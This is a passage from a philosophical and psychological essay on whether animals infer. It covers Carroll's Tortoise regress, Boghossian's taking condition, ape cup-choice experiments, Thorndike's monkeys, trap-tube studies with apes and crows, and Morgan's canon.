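The main difficulty for the taking condition comes from a comic dialogue that Stout published in *Mind* in 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles try to make the Tortoise accept a small piece of Euclid:

- A: If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle each equal one and the same line.
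- Z: Those two sides therefore equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that *if* A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept this too, and they write it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C but can still wonder whether Z must be true if A, B and C are, so Achilles has to add D. When the narrator returns several months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise thinks they have done a thousand and one steps, with several million to come. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in an introduction to the dialogue that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

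Suppose that taking one's premises to support one's conclusion means *believing* that they do. The woman choosing her shoes then believes that it rained, that the streets are wet if it rained, and that these two premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet. If she needs the third belief to get from the first two to her conclusion, she seems to need a fourth to get there from those three, and so on without end, so she would never reach the conclusion.

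Boghossian accepts that this would be fatal, and looks for another kind of taking. He considers the idea that to infer is to follow a rule. Suppose the rule is that you must answer every email as soon as it arrives. To follow it, you have to know the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and infer that you must answer it. Following a rule would then require an inference, which would itself require following a rule, so we could never begin. Defining rule-following as a tendency to behave as the rule requires doesn't help, because the rule was supposed to explain the tendency, and because the depressive also tends to have one thought after another without inferring the second from the first.

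Boghossian (2012) saw no way out except to say that we cannot analyse rule-following any further. Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, thought he should drop the taking condition instead. Boghossian's solution preserves the difference between the woman and the depressive, but it gives us very little to look for when we ask whether a dog is inferring.

Boghossian was more hopeful later, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). He says that in basic cases it simply strikes us that if our premises are true, our conclusion must be true too. We do not work this out, and we do not need another inference to get from this impression to the conclusion. He compares this to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When it comes to her left, she hits a backhand without having to deduce this from her intention.

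The tennis player is a good answer to half the problem, because she shows how a general policy can guide a particular act directly. The harder half is to say what the depressive lacks, because each time Boghossian describes it as a further thought, the Tortoise can ask about that thought too. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, follows the philosopher Eric Marcus in objecting that an impression that the conclusion follows is still an attitude to a supposed fact. If the step from the rain to the wet streets needed something to justify it, so does the impression. Boghossian can reply that an impression is like seeing something, which doesn't need the same kind of justification. But then it is less obvious why the step needed the impression to be acceptable.

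### The bicycle against the tree

Children may also reason without meeting the taking condition. Luke is playing hide-and-seek with Drew and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may have no concept of a premise, or of one thing being evidence for another.

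Boghossian raised this example himself, and in 2018 he responded to it by arranging inferences in grades. In the top grade, 2.0, a person asks what follows from something she believes, sees that a conclusion follows, and knows why. He grades the wet streets inference 1.5, since the conclusion arrives without any apparent thought about support. An inference by a child who may not even be capable of that thought is graded 1.25. To count all of these as inferences, he says that the taking is tacit in the lower grades. Similarly, we learn to operate a phone by following explicit instructions. Later we unlock it while thinking about other things, but the instructions still guide us, and we try to recall them when the phone does not respond.

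This is plausible for an adult who once thought the matter through, but Luke never did, so his case is unlike the phone example. Boghossian also mentions using a language, which fits Luke better because children follow rules of grammar long before anyone states them. But a rule that nobody has stated to Luke, and that he could not state himself, is hard to distinguish from the mere tendency that Boghossian had rejected. Boghossian suggests that children grasp the idea of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they begin to distinguish appearance from reality, but he offers this as a guess and says he does not know the research.

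Boghossian leaves animals and machines out of his account of inference, more because of how he wants to use the word than because of what goes on in them. He uses it for the process by which someone acquires a reason for a belief, a reason we can assess as good or bad and hold her responsible for, as when we tell a child not to jump to conclusions. He thinks that animals could not have done otherwise in the relevant sense, and that if a machine goes wrong we blame its makers or users. So an animal might find its way through any number of forks in a path without inferring anything in his sense.

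Other philosophers think that even adults often infer without taking their premises to support their conclusions. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge that we ordinarily think we gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test: a good theory of inference should explain why it is very odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that they are wet." G. E. Moore noticed a similar oddity in "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Boghossian believes that the taking condition explains why the first statement is odd. Dogs cannot make such statements, so we cannot use this test on them.

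Melis tries to state the taking condition so that an animal could meet it. Part of his proposal is that a reasoner must be sensitive to its premises, and we can observe this sensitivity from outside. Sam, for example, hates Real Madrid. She hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. Her evidence is excellent, since the two teams were playing each other, but she would have reached the same conclusion from almost anything, so it is only an accident that she based it on a good reason. To infer, she would have to avoid drawing the conclusion from irrelevant premises and give it up if she learned that Barcelona had not won.

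The other part concerns how this seems to the thinker. Melis suggests that the thinker has a feeling that a step is right or wrong. In some experiments, people and other animals learn to choose one symbol when a picture contains a dense pattern of dots and another when it contains a sparse one. A correct choice earns a reward, and a mistake means a wait. They then get a third symbol that lets them skip the picture without a penalty, and they tend to use it when the picture is hard to classify. A feeling of uncertainty could lead them to do this without any thoughts about their own thoughts. Because a feeling is not a belief that something follows, the Tortoise cannot write it down as another premise.

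The feeling alone is not enough to make a thought an inference. Melis acknowledges that such feelings are a poor guide to whether an argument is valid, and that people tend to feel sure of an argument when its conclusion sounds plausible. The depressive might also feel quite certain about the suffering, but his gloomy thought is not an inference because it does not depend on his having any evidence for it. The observable half of the proposal is therefore more useful. We can check whether the dog takes the second path if it finds the scent there, and whether it still runs down the third without sniffing if there is a fourth.

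### Reasons without principles

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that we act intelligently only if we first think of a principle and then apply it. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules for reasoning. Thinking of a principle is also something we can do cleverly or stupidly, and if doing it cleverly required first thinking of another principle, we could never start. Ryle had already used Carroll's dialogue to make a similar point. A pupil might accept every premise and every rule of logic that his teacher writes down and still be unable to follow the argument. He needs to learn how to reason from them, and the teacher can't teach him that by giving him more to believe.

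Ryle distinguished intelligent action from mere habit. In a mere habit, each performance repeats the last one, whereas someone acting intelligently is still learning. He describes a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark, who watches where he puts his feet and is ready for a slip. The mountaineer is thinking about what he is doing, though he may not be thinking of any principles. By this standard, we cannot tell from a single dash whether Chrysippus's dog is acting intelligently. We would have to see whether it changes what it does when the ground is wet and the scent is faint, or when it has just made a mistake.

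Susan Hurley argued in 2003 that an animal can have reasons that work only in particular contexts, which she described as "islands of practical rationality". Philosophers often assume that anyone who has really grasped a reason can use it anywhere, but Hurley thought that acting for a reason didn't require this. Sarah Boysen's experiments with chimpanzees suggest what such an island might be like. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish it pointed to went to another chimpanzee. It kept pointing to the larger helping and losing it. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that the chimpanzee had learned, it could act on its reason to choose the smaller amount, and so get the larger helping.

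People have islands too, as Melis's discussion of a famous puzzle shows. Four cards lie on a table, and you have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct cards to turn over are the vowel and the odd number, but most people choose wrongly. When the rule is that a sealed letter must have a 50-lire stamp, which has the same logic, most people correctly check the sealed letter and the one with a different stamp. If a reason had to be available in every context, we would have to say that most people did not have one even when they checked the right letters.

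There must be some limit to how narrow a context can be. If a dog could find its prey only at one particular fork in a path, calling the fork a context would not make the dog's habit into a reason. Hurley addressed this by requiring some flexibility within the context, so that an animal can pursue one end by different means and use the same means for different ends.

José Luis Bermúdez, also in 2003, tried to describe what an animal might use in place of logic. A logician thinks "the hare is not on the first path" by denying the whole thought that the hare is on that path. An animal might instead think of the hare as absent from it. The animal only has to treat presence and absence as incompatible, like safety and danger, and needs no concept of negation or truth. Bermúdez calls this proto-logic. It lets a dog think something like "absent here, absent there, so present on that one", where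 the "so" comes from what the dog has learned about how animals move along paths.

The dog could have this without knowing that the same pattern applies to hares, cups and theorems. Bermúdez thinks that recognising that the pattern is general requires thinking about thoughts, which requires language. So on his view the dog infers, but not because the argument has a valid form. The card experiment suggests that people usually don't infer for that reason either.

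### Whether there is anyone there to infer

Donald Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs, and so has nothing to infer from. Rescorla (2012), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, places Davidson in a tradition that goes back to Descartes.

One of Davidson's arguments uses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat seems to run up an oak but runs up a maple instead, and the dog stands barking under the oak. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether it also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be the oldest. He thinks that nothing about the dog could settle this, and that a belief needs many other beliefs to make it definite. But we may have chosen words that are too precise for the dog. We can still say that it expects to find the cat in the oak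 rather than in the next tree, and that it would be disappointed to find the oak empty.

His other argument, which is more important for inference, is that to believe something you must understand that you could be wrong, and so you need the concept of a belief. He thinks you can acquire that concept only by communicating with other speakers. Imagine that Chrysippus's dog finds nothing on the third path, stops, and runs back to the fork. Davidson would say that the dog is not surprised in the full sense, because it does not realise that something it believed was false.

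Melis answers with the example of a chimpanzee that guesses there is food in a certain cup and then sees that the cup is empty. To change its mind, it only has to stop representing the food as being there and start representing it as being somewhere else. It can do this without thinking about its own thoughts. This is a convincing account of how a mind might correct itself, but Davidson could reply that a thermostat also corrects itself, and that we have not yet shown that the chimpanzee has a mind to change. Melis notes, however, that Davidson's kind of argument has lost support because it requires anyone who has beliefs to have very sophisticated concepts, such as truth and belief. It would deny beliefs to babies as well as dogs, and we would then have to explain how children learn to talk without believing anything.

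### Similarity and correction

Cameron Buckner opposes the tradition that says creatures without language cannot make rational inferences. He combines Locke's idea that we can grasp the connection between two thoughts intuitively with Davidson's idea that practical inference is basically a matter of classifying things. On this view, you see that a situation is of a certain kind and act accordingly. Much research suggests that people and animals classify things by their similarity to examples they already know. Buckner argues that a judgment of similarity can be a rational inference if the animal is also open to correction.

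Morgan's chick was open to correction in this way. The orange peel made it wary of egg yolk, and a cautious peck restored its confidence. Boghossian quotes the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who contrasts an animal that lacks this openness with one that has it. If you roll a small lead pellet in front of a frog, it swallows the pellet as if it were a fly, and it does the same with the next pellet and the one after. The piping plover, a ground-nesting bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it has found that animal to be harmless.

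Kornblith says that the plover reasons, because it moves from one representation of the world to another on the basis of what they represent. Boghossian replies that the depressive does this too, without reasoning. Kornblith could answer better by appealing to openness to correction, since the plover's display depends on what it has learned about the visitor, while nothing the depressive discovers changes his gloom. But openness to correction is not enough alone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule corrects a single number after every surprise, and it would be odd to call that inference. Buckner also requires the animal to judge what kind of situation it is in and to act on that judgment.

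His account fits a dog that has been at many forks better than a dog at its first. The experienced dog may recognise a familiar kind of situation. The novice would have to see that the fork resembles other places where it had searched every spot but one, and a dog that can see that resemblance already has most of the ability we wanted to explain.

*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defends an even more permissive definition of inference. It points out that scientists have spoken of unconscious inferences in perception for more than a century, and denies that inference and association are sharply divided. One reader objected that consciously working from premises to a conclusion requires a capacity that a creature either has or lacks. But that capacity could still have developed gradually, as the power of analysis may have.

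### Apes, cups and probabilities

Psychologists who study animals usually avoid asking whether an animal takes its premises to support its conclusion. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, sees no reason to define rationality in advance as something only humans have. Melis describes two signs of inference that many researchers accept. An animal typically improves gradually through associative learning, whereas an animal that infers can succeed on the first trial. An animal that infers should also do better when there is a cause it can understand than when the experimenter has paired two things arbitrarily. The rats that stopped pressing a lever for a food they had come to dislike show the first sign, since they had never before pressed the lever while disliking the food.

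In 2004 Josep Call tested great apes with a task very similar to Chrysippus's story. He showed each ape two empty cups, then put a screen in front of the cups. The ape saw food go behind the screen but not which cup it went into. Call then removed the screen, showed the ape that one cup was empty, and let it choose. Many apes immediately chose the other cup.

He also gave the apes evidence they could hear but not see. A cup of food rattled when he shook it, and an empty cup made no noise. When he shook only the empty cup, the apes as a group tended to choose the other one, although they had neither seen nor heard any food in it. Further tests made it unlikely that they were just attracted to noisy cups or avoiding silent ones, and Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise.

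This looks like "P or Q; not P; therefore Q", but several simpler processes would lead an ape to the same cup. The ape might just avoid a cup it has seen is empty. Melis thinks later experiments make this explanation unlikely, because apes also succeed when they do not see an empty cup. Susan Carey and her colleagues suggest that an ape may look in the remaining cup because it is the only place left, without being sure that the food is there. It might never have thought that the food was in one or the other.

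Rescorla offers a similar alternative for the dog. He thinks we can explain its behavior equally well by supposing that it has a map of its surroundings and estimates how likely the prey is to be in each place. *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009) describes how robotics researchers use such maps for navigation. A map's structure is geometric rather than logical, so it can show where a path is without containing anything like "or" or "not".

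Suppose the dog starts by treating the three paths as equally likely, and that it misses the scent one time in ten on the path the prey took. Each time it sniffs a path and smells nothing, it multiplies that path's probability by one tenth, then rescales all three probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent.

| | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
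| Nothing on the first | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| Nothing on the second | 8% | 8% | 83% |

The dog has good reason to run down the third path, and if its prey is getting away, it may not be worth stopping to sniff. But the dog has not deduced anything. It would behave in the same way if it allowed that the prey might have gone through a hedge instead. If it gave the hedge a 10 per cent chance at first and each path 30 per cent, it would end by giving the third path about 65 per cent. The deduction would fail here because its first premise is that the prey took one of the paths, whereas Rescorla's dog can choose sensibly without assuming that.

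In a 2023 study, Jan Engelmann and his colleagues tried to separate deduction from guessing. They first repeated the task with two cups, and their chimpanzees chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials. Of the 16 animals, 14 did well above chance. They then used three cups, hiding one piece of apple behind a screen that covered cup A and another behind a screen that covered cups B and C. Cup A had to contain apple, while B and C each had an even chance. The chimpanzees chose A only 51 per cent of the time, which made the researchers doubt that the animals had used logic with two cups.

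Melis thinks this is too hasty. With two cups, the chimpanzee can eliminate one, but with three it can't eliminate any, because each may contain food, and it has to compare a certainty with an even chance. Apes sometimes find this comparison difficult for other reasons. Most people who had never studied logic would do badly on university logic problems, but you would not conclude that they could not manage "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". He also questions the researchers' decision to count 50 per cent as chance, since an animal choosing at random among three cups would choose A only a third of the time. A few of the chimpanzees chose A about 75 per cent of the time.

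The chimpanzees also had little to gain by choosing correctly. A chimpanzee that picked a side at random, and then a cup on that side, would choose A half the time. It would get apple on all of those trials and on half of the others, or 75% of trials overall. Always choosing A would raise this only to 100%.

More generally, Melis objects to treating certainty as the mark of deduction. You can follow a long proof correctly and still worry that you have made a mistake, and you can be practically certain that the sun will rise without having deduced it. So even if we knew how confident Chrysippus's dog was, we still wouldn't know whether it had used a disjunctive syllogism.

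In 2001 John Watson and his colleagues tested real dogs, along with children aged four to six. The dogs and children saw that a desirable object had disappeared from a container after the container passed behind three screens. After finding nothing behind two of the screens, the children tended to speed up as they went to the last one, whereas the dogs slowed down. Someone who reasons by elimination should become more confident as the alternatives run out. Rescorla's map predicts this too, since each failure makes the remaining places more likely. The dogs behaved more as if each failure weakened their expectation of finding anything. They may only have been losing interest, and looking for a toy is different from hunting a hare, but these dogs do not seem to have had the same thought as Preston's hound.

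### What the choice of definition decides

According to Boghossian, even an ape that always finds the food does not infer, because his objection is about whether the ape is responsible for what it thinks. By Buckner's standard, it probably does infer. We can't predict what the ape will do next from either verdict. Someone could consistently accept Boghossian's definition and predict that the ape will succeed with four cups, or accept Buckner's and predict that it will fail.

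The definition we choose determines what kind of criticism makes sense. If an ape infers in Boghossian's sense, we can ask whether it should have known better. There may be no point in blaming an ape that infers only in Buckner's sense, though we can ask whether its judgment was accurate and whether it will learn from the mistake. Hume thought custom was enough for inference, but he could still distinguish a careful person from a careless one.

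We need experiments to find out how a dog chooses a path, but we don't first need to agree whether to call it inference. If somebody adds a fourth path, a dog that keeps track of the paths it has eliminated should sniff again, while one that has learned to run after two failures should not. A dog with a map should be slower to give up a path on a wet day, when it is more likely to have missed the scent.

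## Tests that separate a working habit from a grasped principle

Psychologists would call adding a fourth path to the dog's fork a *transfer test*. An animal or a person learns one version of a task, then an experimenter changes something and watches what the learner does. She can keep the principle that makes the action work and change how everything looks, or keep the appearance and change what works.

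Suppose a child has learned to get a marble out of a red box by tipping it to the left, toward a hole in its side. The experimenter hands him a green tin with a hole in the far end. Later she brings back the red box, but with the hole on the right.

| | Child who has learned "tip the red box left" | Child who knows the marble rolls down and out of the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Green tin, hole at the far end | Has to start again, or tips it left | Tips it away from himself |
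| Red box, hole on the right | Tips it left | Tips it right |

The first attempt matters most, because after that either child can learn from what happened. A failure with the tin is not conclusive, since the child may dislike the tin or be bored with marbles. A success can also mislead if the new object is too much like the old one, because habits spread to similar things. Spence used this to explain how an animal could choose a square it had never been rewarded for choosing.

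The second kind of change has to make the old action fail. If the experimenter drills an extra hole on the right and leaves the left one open, the marble comes out either way. A child who keeps tipping the box to the left has made no mistake and may understand the box perfectly.

### The ball and the bone

Morgan's experiment with the ball and the corner was an early test of the second kind. When the ball began to bounce right instead of left, Tony took his old short cut and searched the wrong side. Morgan repeated the throw three times with similar results. A dog that knew the bounce depended on the throw could have used the throw to tell where to run, since the way balls bounce had not changed, but Tony acted as one would expect from habit. The right-hand side itself gave him no difficulty, because the next day, when Morgan threw the ball only just ahead of him, he followed it there and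 caught it.

Alexander Hill's terrier Peter had learned to open a box by lifting its latch. As Peter improved, Hill shortened the latch and tightened a spring behind the door until the dog could lift the latch only with a deliberate effort. Hill then shut a bone in the box to find out whether a dog could draw a simple inference, and Peter at first left the box closed.

Neither result of this test could have settled the question. Peter opened the box whenever he saw it closed, so if he had opened it at once, he might only have been doing his usual trick. Hill recognized this and chose a hot, strong-smelling bone partly to make the latch less tempting, but the bone was also a distraction that could explain Peter's failure. When Peter finally went straight to the box and opened it, the bone was cold, and Hill could not tell whether the dog had now combined the two facts or had just noticed the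 latch again.

### Thorndike's signals

Thorndike tested three capuchin monkeys (genus *Cebus*) and looked for the difference between habit and thought in their scores. He first taught a monkey to come to the bottom of its cage whenever he reached for a piece of food. Then he began feeding it only when he reached with his left hand. He thought that a monkey that had ideas of the two signals and of what followed them should change suddenly from complete failure to complete success.

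Some of the records of Thorndike's monkeys showed sudden improvement, but others did not. Monkey No. 1 came down for the wrong hand on all of its first ten trials. In the next nine sets of ten it made 7, 6, 7, 9, 9, 4, 0, 3 and 2 mistakes, and then none in 70 trials. The drop from 9 to 0 looks like sudden understanding. Thorndike admitted that if all his records had been as sudden as the best of them, he would have had to credit the monkeys either with learning as people do or with forming associations at a marvellous speed. But with one pair of cards, No. 1 responded correctly to the "no food" card on 27 of 30 trials, and then got it wrong about one time in four for a hundred trials or more.

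He also saw that a sudden change in the score might hide a gradual change in the monkey. Its impulse to come down could weaken a little each time without affecting the score, until it was too weak to make the monkey move. So the shape of a learning curve is poor evidence for or against understanding.

We learn more from Thorndike's changes to the signals. He showed No. 1 a buff diamond for food and a black one for no food, with the black card three quarters of an inch further back. He then replaced the diamonds with cards marked YES and N, in the same two positions, and the monkey learned to tell these apart too. But when Thorndike moved the black diamond to the front, the monkey was "much confused". It had probably been watching how far back the card was rather than what was marked on it. After several more experiments with one card behind the other, Thorndike made the distances equal. In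 the autumn he tried the left and right hands as signals again in a new room with a new cage, and No. 1 made no progress in 80 trials with signals it had once mastered.

The monkeys' work with fastenings had similar gaps. No. 1 could open a door by turning a bar, but when Thorndike added a second bar, the monkey turned the first one thirteen times before trying the other. It could pull a loop of wire off a nail but failed with a similar loop of string, though the limp string may just have been harder to handle. Another monkey watched Thorndike press a lever to open a box, first ten times and then fifteen more, and still could not do it.

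Thorndike concluded that the monkeys had no general stock of ideas to guide them. He left open whether they had a few ideas of very familiar things, such as coming down for a bit of banana, or only formed associations very quickly. This is more careful than his statement elsewhere in the monograph that he found no evidence of reasoning. He also said that monkeys could lack reason and still have minds continuous with ours, since he suspected that reasoning was a by-product of having a great many free ideas.

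### Problems an animal can see

An animal cannot show that it understands a mechanism it never sees. Morgan raised this objection to Thorndike's puzzle boxes in an 1898 review, which Fitzpatrick and Goodrich quote. In some boxes the string ran out of sight and the bolt was hidden, and he suggested that a starving kitten in a cramped cage was unlikely to act rationally. He agreed that the escape times gave no sign of reasoning, but he argued that the cats had not had a fair chance to reason.

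Hobhouse gave his animals more of a chance. He did much of his work at Belle Vue, a zoo in Manchester, where he could set similar problems to species as different as an elephant and a chimpanzee. For instance, the animals had to pull in food on a string or draw it within reach with a stick, and he often showed them what to do. Most of them could learn what worked without seeing why, as with the push-back bolt.

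In a passage that Morgan quotes, Hobhouse wrote that an animal expects a result because of a parallel case in its past, without analysing what the two cases have in common. If he is right, an animal can pass a transfer test by applying an old lesson to a new problem, without having separated out the principle. The experimenter then has to find out how different a problem can be before the lesson no longer transfers.

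Povinelli and Henley (2020) place Hobhouse among the first people to study animal tool use by experiment, though Köhler's work with chimpanzees, boxes, sticks and strings became better known. Köhler took many of his problems from Hobhouse. He put everything the ape needed in plain view, so that it could in principle see the solution before it moved. His chimpanzees dragged boxes under fruit that hung out of reach and piled one on another. But they built very badly, and might press a box against a wall at a convenient height as if it would stay there. They seem to have understood that a box brings the fruit nearer, but not what holds a box up. This result is more informative than a pass or a fail because we can see which relation they missed.

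Köhler's apes had spent their early lives in the wild, and nobody knew what they had already done with sticks. Morgan would have wanted to know this before calling any of their solutions an insight.

### The trap-tube

In the 1990s Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli devised a task that became the standard test of whether animals understand a simple mechanism. A piece of food lies in a clear horizontal tube, and the animal pushes it out with a stick. A hole in the middle of the tube opens into a small well, called the trap. If the animal puts the stick in at the wrong end, it pushes the food into the trap and loses it.

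| Animals | Tested | Learned to avoid the trap | What the successful animals did when the task changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchins (1994) | 4 | 1 | Got the food on only a fifth of trials when the trap was off centre |
| Chimpanzees (1995) | 5 | 2 | Coped with a trap off centre, after one mistake and three mistakes |
| Chimpanzees (2000) | 4 | 1 | Went on avoiding a harmless trap, on 39 trials out of 40 |
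| Rooks (2006) | 8 | 7 | One solved both of the last two versions |
| Rooks (2007) | 7 | 3 | None solved the new versions |
| New Caledonian crows (2008) | 6 | 3 | All three solved a task that looked quite different, but failed with two open holes |

The successful capuchin seems to have put the stick in at whichever end was further from the food, regardless of where the trap was. This always works when the trap is in the centre. If the food is to the left of the trap, for example, the right-hand end is further away, and a push from there sends the food out on the left. But if the trap is near the left-hand end and the food is between the trap and the centre, the right-hand end is still further away, and a push from there sends the food into the trap. The capuchin kept pushing from the further end anyway. Moving the trap was a good test because the old action failed, and an animal watching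 the trap would have changed what it did.

The two chimpanzees tested in 1995 did much better with the trap off centre. They may have understood the trap from the start, or lost the food once or twice and quickly learned a second rule. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that moving the trap excludes a rule about distance but not a rule such as "always push the food away from the trap".

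Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues tried to rule that out by turning the tube over, so that the trap was on top and the food could no longer fall into it. Their one successful chimpanzee, Megan, still pushed from the end further from the food on all but one of 40 trials. They concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked. Povinelli thinks chimpanzees notice regularities and act on them, but do not explain them by thinking about things they cannot observe, such as gravity. In Horner and Whiten (2007), two of six chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, but neither showed any sign of knowing how it trapped the food. Children of three and four showed no sign of knowing either, and copied whatever a demonstrator did whether it mattered or not, but children of five and six mastered the task.

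### What students do with a harmless trap

Turning the tube over is like drilling a second hole in the red box. Megan's old action still got her the food, so she had no reason to change it. Povinelli's argument works only if an animal that understood the trap would now use the two ends about equally, and nobody had checked whether people do.

Ten American undergraduates then tried a version with opaque tubes and chocolates. When a trap was working but avoidable, they got the chocolate out on all 50 trials. When the trap was upside down and the chocolate lay nearer one end, they pushed from the further end on 36 of 40 trials, almost as consistently as Megan. Another 24 students, who only looked at diagrams and said what they would do, chose the further end 88 times out of 96.

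The students also pushed from the end further from the chocolate when the tube had no trap, so fear of harmless traps does not explain their choice. When the chocolate was exactly in the middle, the first group used each end equally often. The students apparently preferred the further end because pushing from there moves the chocolate a shorter distance. In Megan's tube the trap was in the centre, so the food was always nearer one end, and a preference for short pushes would have looked the same as ignorance of the trap.

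People gave another reason for avoiding a hole in a related task, the trap-table, in which an animal chooses one of two rakes to pull food towards itself across a surface. Nineteen students saw drawings of a table with a hole on one side, placed where it was unlikely to catch the food. Fifteen of them chose the side with no hole in one drawing, and 16 did in the other. Nearly all explained that this made them less likely to lose the reward, so they avoided the hole because they understood what holes do.

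Megan's 39 choices are what we should expect whether or not she understood the trap. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to put the food in the middle of the upturned tube, where the length of the push no longer matters.

### Crows, rooks and gravity

Birds have given the best results so far. In 2006 Amanda Seed and her colleagues gave eight rooks a tube with two traps, only one of which would catch the food. They put the stick in place beforehand so that the birds didn't have to handle a tool. Seven rooks solved it. The last two versions used only kinds of trap that had been safe before, but a change elsewhere in the apparatus made one of them the wrong choice. A bird that had only learned what a bad trap looked like couldn't use that to choose between them. One of the seven rooks solved both versions, which is some evidence that it grasped the principle, but not much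 evidence about rooks in general.

In *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008) gave similar tubes to six New Caledonian crows, a species that makes hooked tools in the wild. Three learned to avoid the trap, and kept avoiding it after the researchers removed features such as the blue rim around the hole. These three then solved the trap-table, which works on the same principle as the tube but looks very different. Great apes have often failed to transfer what they know between the two tasks.

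To check whether these crows simply disliked holes, the researchers gave the table to eight crows that had never seen the tube, and none did better than chance in 20 trials. The three might also have learned a rule about position, such as never to pull food that lies behind a hole, but they showed no preference for either end when the holes were on the upper side of the tube. We can learn more from this result than from Megan's, because a crow that kept avoiding the harmless hole might have been following a blind rule or being sensibly cautious, but one that stops avoiding it cannot have a blind rule about holes.

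The three crows then failed a test using a tube with two open holes. One hole had a base that would catch the food, and the other had none, so the food would drop through to the crow. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, takes this to mean that the crows understood something about food and holes but not why holes matter. A crow that knew things fall until something stops them should have checked which hole had a base.

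Taylor describes the same pattern in another task. Crows that had pushed down a platform with their beaks to release food dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. They may have understood that the platform needs a hard enough push, or only that something has to touch it. When experimenters offered them heavy objects that would work and very light ones that would not, the crows that solved the task showed no preference. In an earlier experiment, some had tried a feather. So if the crows were reasoning about the task at all, they seem to have been reasoning about contact rather than force.

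An animal may know something and fail to use it in a particular task. In another experiment, crows worked out how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze, so failing a task that involves weight doesn't show that they know nothing about it. Great apes did better on a wider trap-tube that let them pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots have failed most versions of the tube, though a simple preference for one side may hide what they understand. The paper describes a newer version with no tools or transparent walls, in which the parrot moves the food along a table with its beak.

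Taylor suggests raising the difficulty one step at a time in the same apparatus. The experimenter would first test whether the animal can infer that a hidden object is there. Then she would test whether it can infer that something hidden, such as a person behind a screen, caused what it saw. Finally, she would test whether it can infer something that nobody can ever see, such as gravity. If the animal passed the first two tests and failed the third, we could say with more confidence than we can now that reasoning about gravity was the difficulty.

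### When both explanations fit

Even a well-designed test often produces results that fit both a simple explanation and a more complex one. Morgan's canon then favours the lower mental process. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich trace this preference to his view that higher processes evolve out of lower ones and so must be rarer. Morgan also thought that Romanes had accepted Darwin's claim that species share ancestors but neglected how natural selection fits each species to its own way of life. He argued that since a dog's body differs so much from ours, we have no reason to expect its mind to be a human mind without the higher faculties.

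Fitzpatrick and Goodrich also notice an ambiguity that most readers of Morgan have missed. Morgan sometimes says only that we must not assume the higher process without further justification. Elsewhere, including in his discussion of the dog that ran straight to the drain, he says we must accept the lower one. Under the first version, we can't say that Megan understood the trap, and under the second, we must say that she didn't.

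Fitzpatrick and Goodrich think it is a mistake to treat Morgan's canon mainly as a rule for choosing between explanations. They read Morgan as telling people who had seen a dog do something clever to go back and find out how the habit had formed. This reading fits well with his complaint about the puzzle boxes, where he defended the higher explanation against a hasty denial. It fits less well with the dog at the drain, where he gave a verdict with only an anecdote and no way to go back and investigate. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich accept that he preferred lower explanations as well as wanting more experiments, and that preference still needs a defence. Morgan also did not always wait for a fair test. In 1903 he counted the new experimental work, including Thorndike's, as confirming that animals probably do not reason, though he had earlier said that Thorndike's method was not conclusive.

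The philosopher Elliott Sober has attacked the argument from evolution. Even if lower processes did come first and are more widespread, it follows only that an animal with the higher process probably has the lower one too. We still wouldn't know which of them produced a particular behaviour in an animal that may have both. People have habits and can also reason, and nobody thinks we should explain everything they do by habit.

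Sober also points out that evolution can support the opposite preference. If two closely related species behave alike, and we know how one of them does it, the guess that assumes least is that both inherited the same process from a common ancestor. Otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways. This argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for crows, since our last common ancestor with birds lived some three hundred million years ago. It also assumes we know how people do it, and the students' preference for short pushes suggests that we may not.

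A better defence of the canon is that people are too ready to see thought in animals. The man who watched Tony struggle with the crooked stick was sure the dog knew where the hitch was. A rule biased against seeing thought may correct for this. But scientists who have trained themselves to be sceptical may need the opposite correction, and it is as much a mistake to deny a chimpanzee an ability it has as to credit it with one it lacks.

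It is also not always clear which explanation the canon favours. Megan may have liked to move her food the shorter distance, or she may have had a fixed rule about traps that she could not suppress. The first explanation is more modest, but it is also the one that leaves open whether she understood.

In a 2008 paper, Fitzpatrick proposed dropping the canon altogether. He thinks we should accept an explanation, high or low, only if the evidence favours it over its rivals. Otherwise, we should say that we don't know.

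We can make this more exact by comparing how likely an observation is under each explanation. In a single trial with Megan's harmless trap, the chance that she pushes from the further end is about 90 per cent if she understands the trap as the students did. If she has only a habit, we can assume the chance is 97.5 per cent, her actual rate. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.92, so seeing her push from the further end multiplies the odds that she understands by 0.92, which hardly changes them. Her other trials add little, since an animal that has settled on one way of pushing will keep using it whatever the reason.

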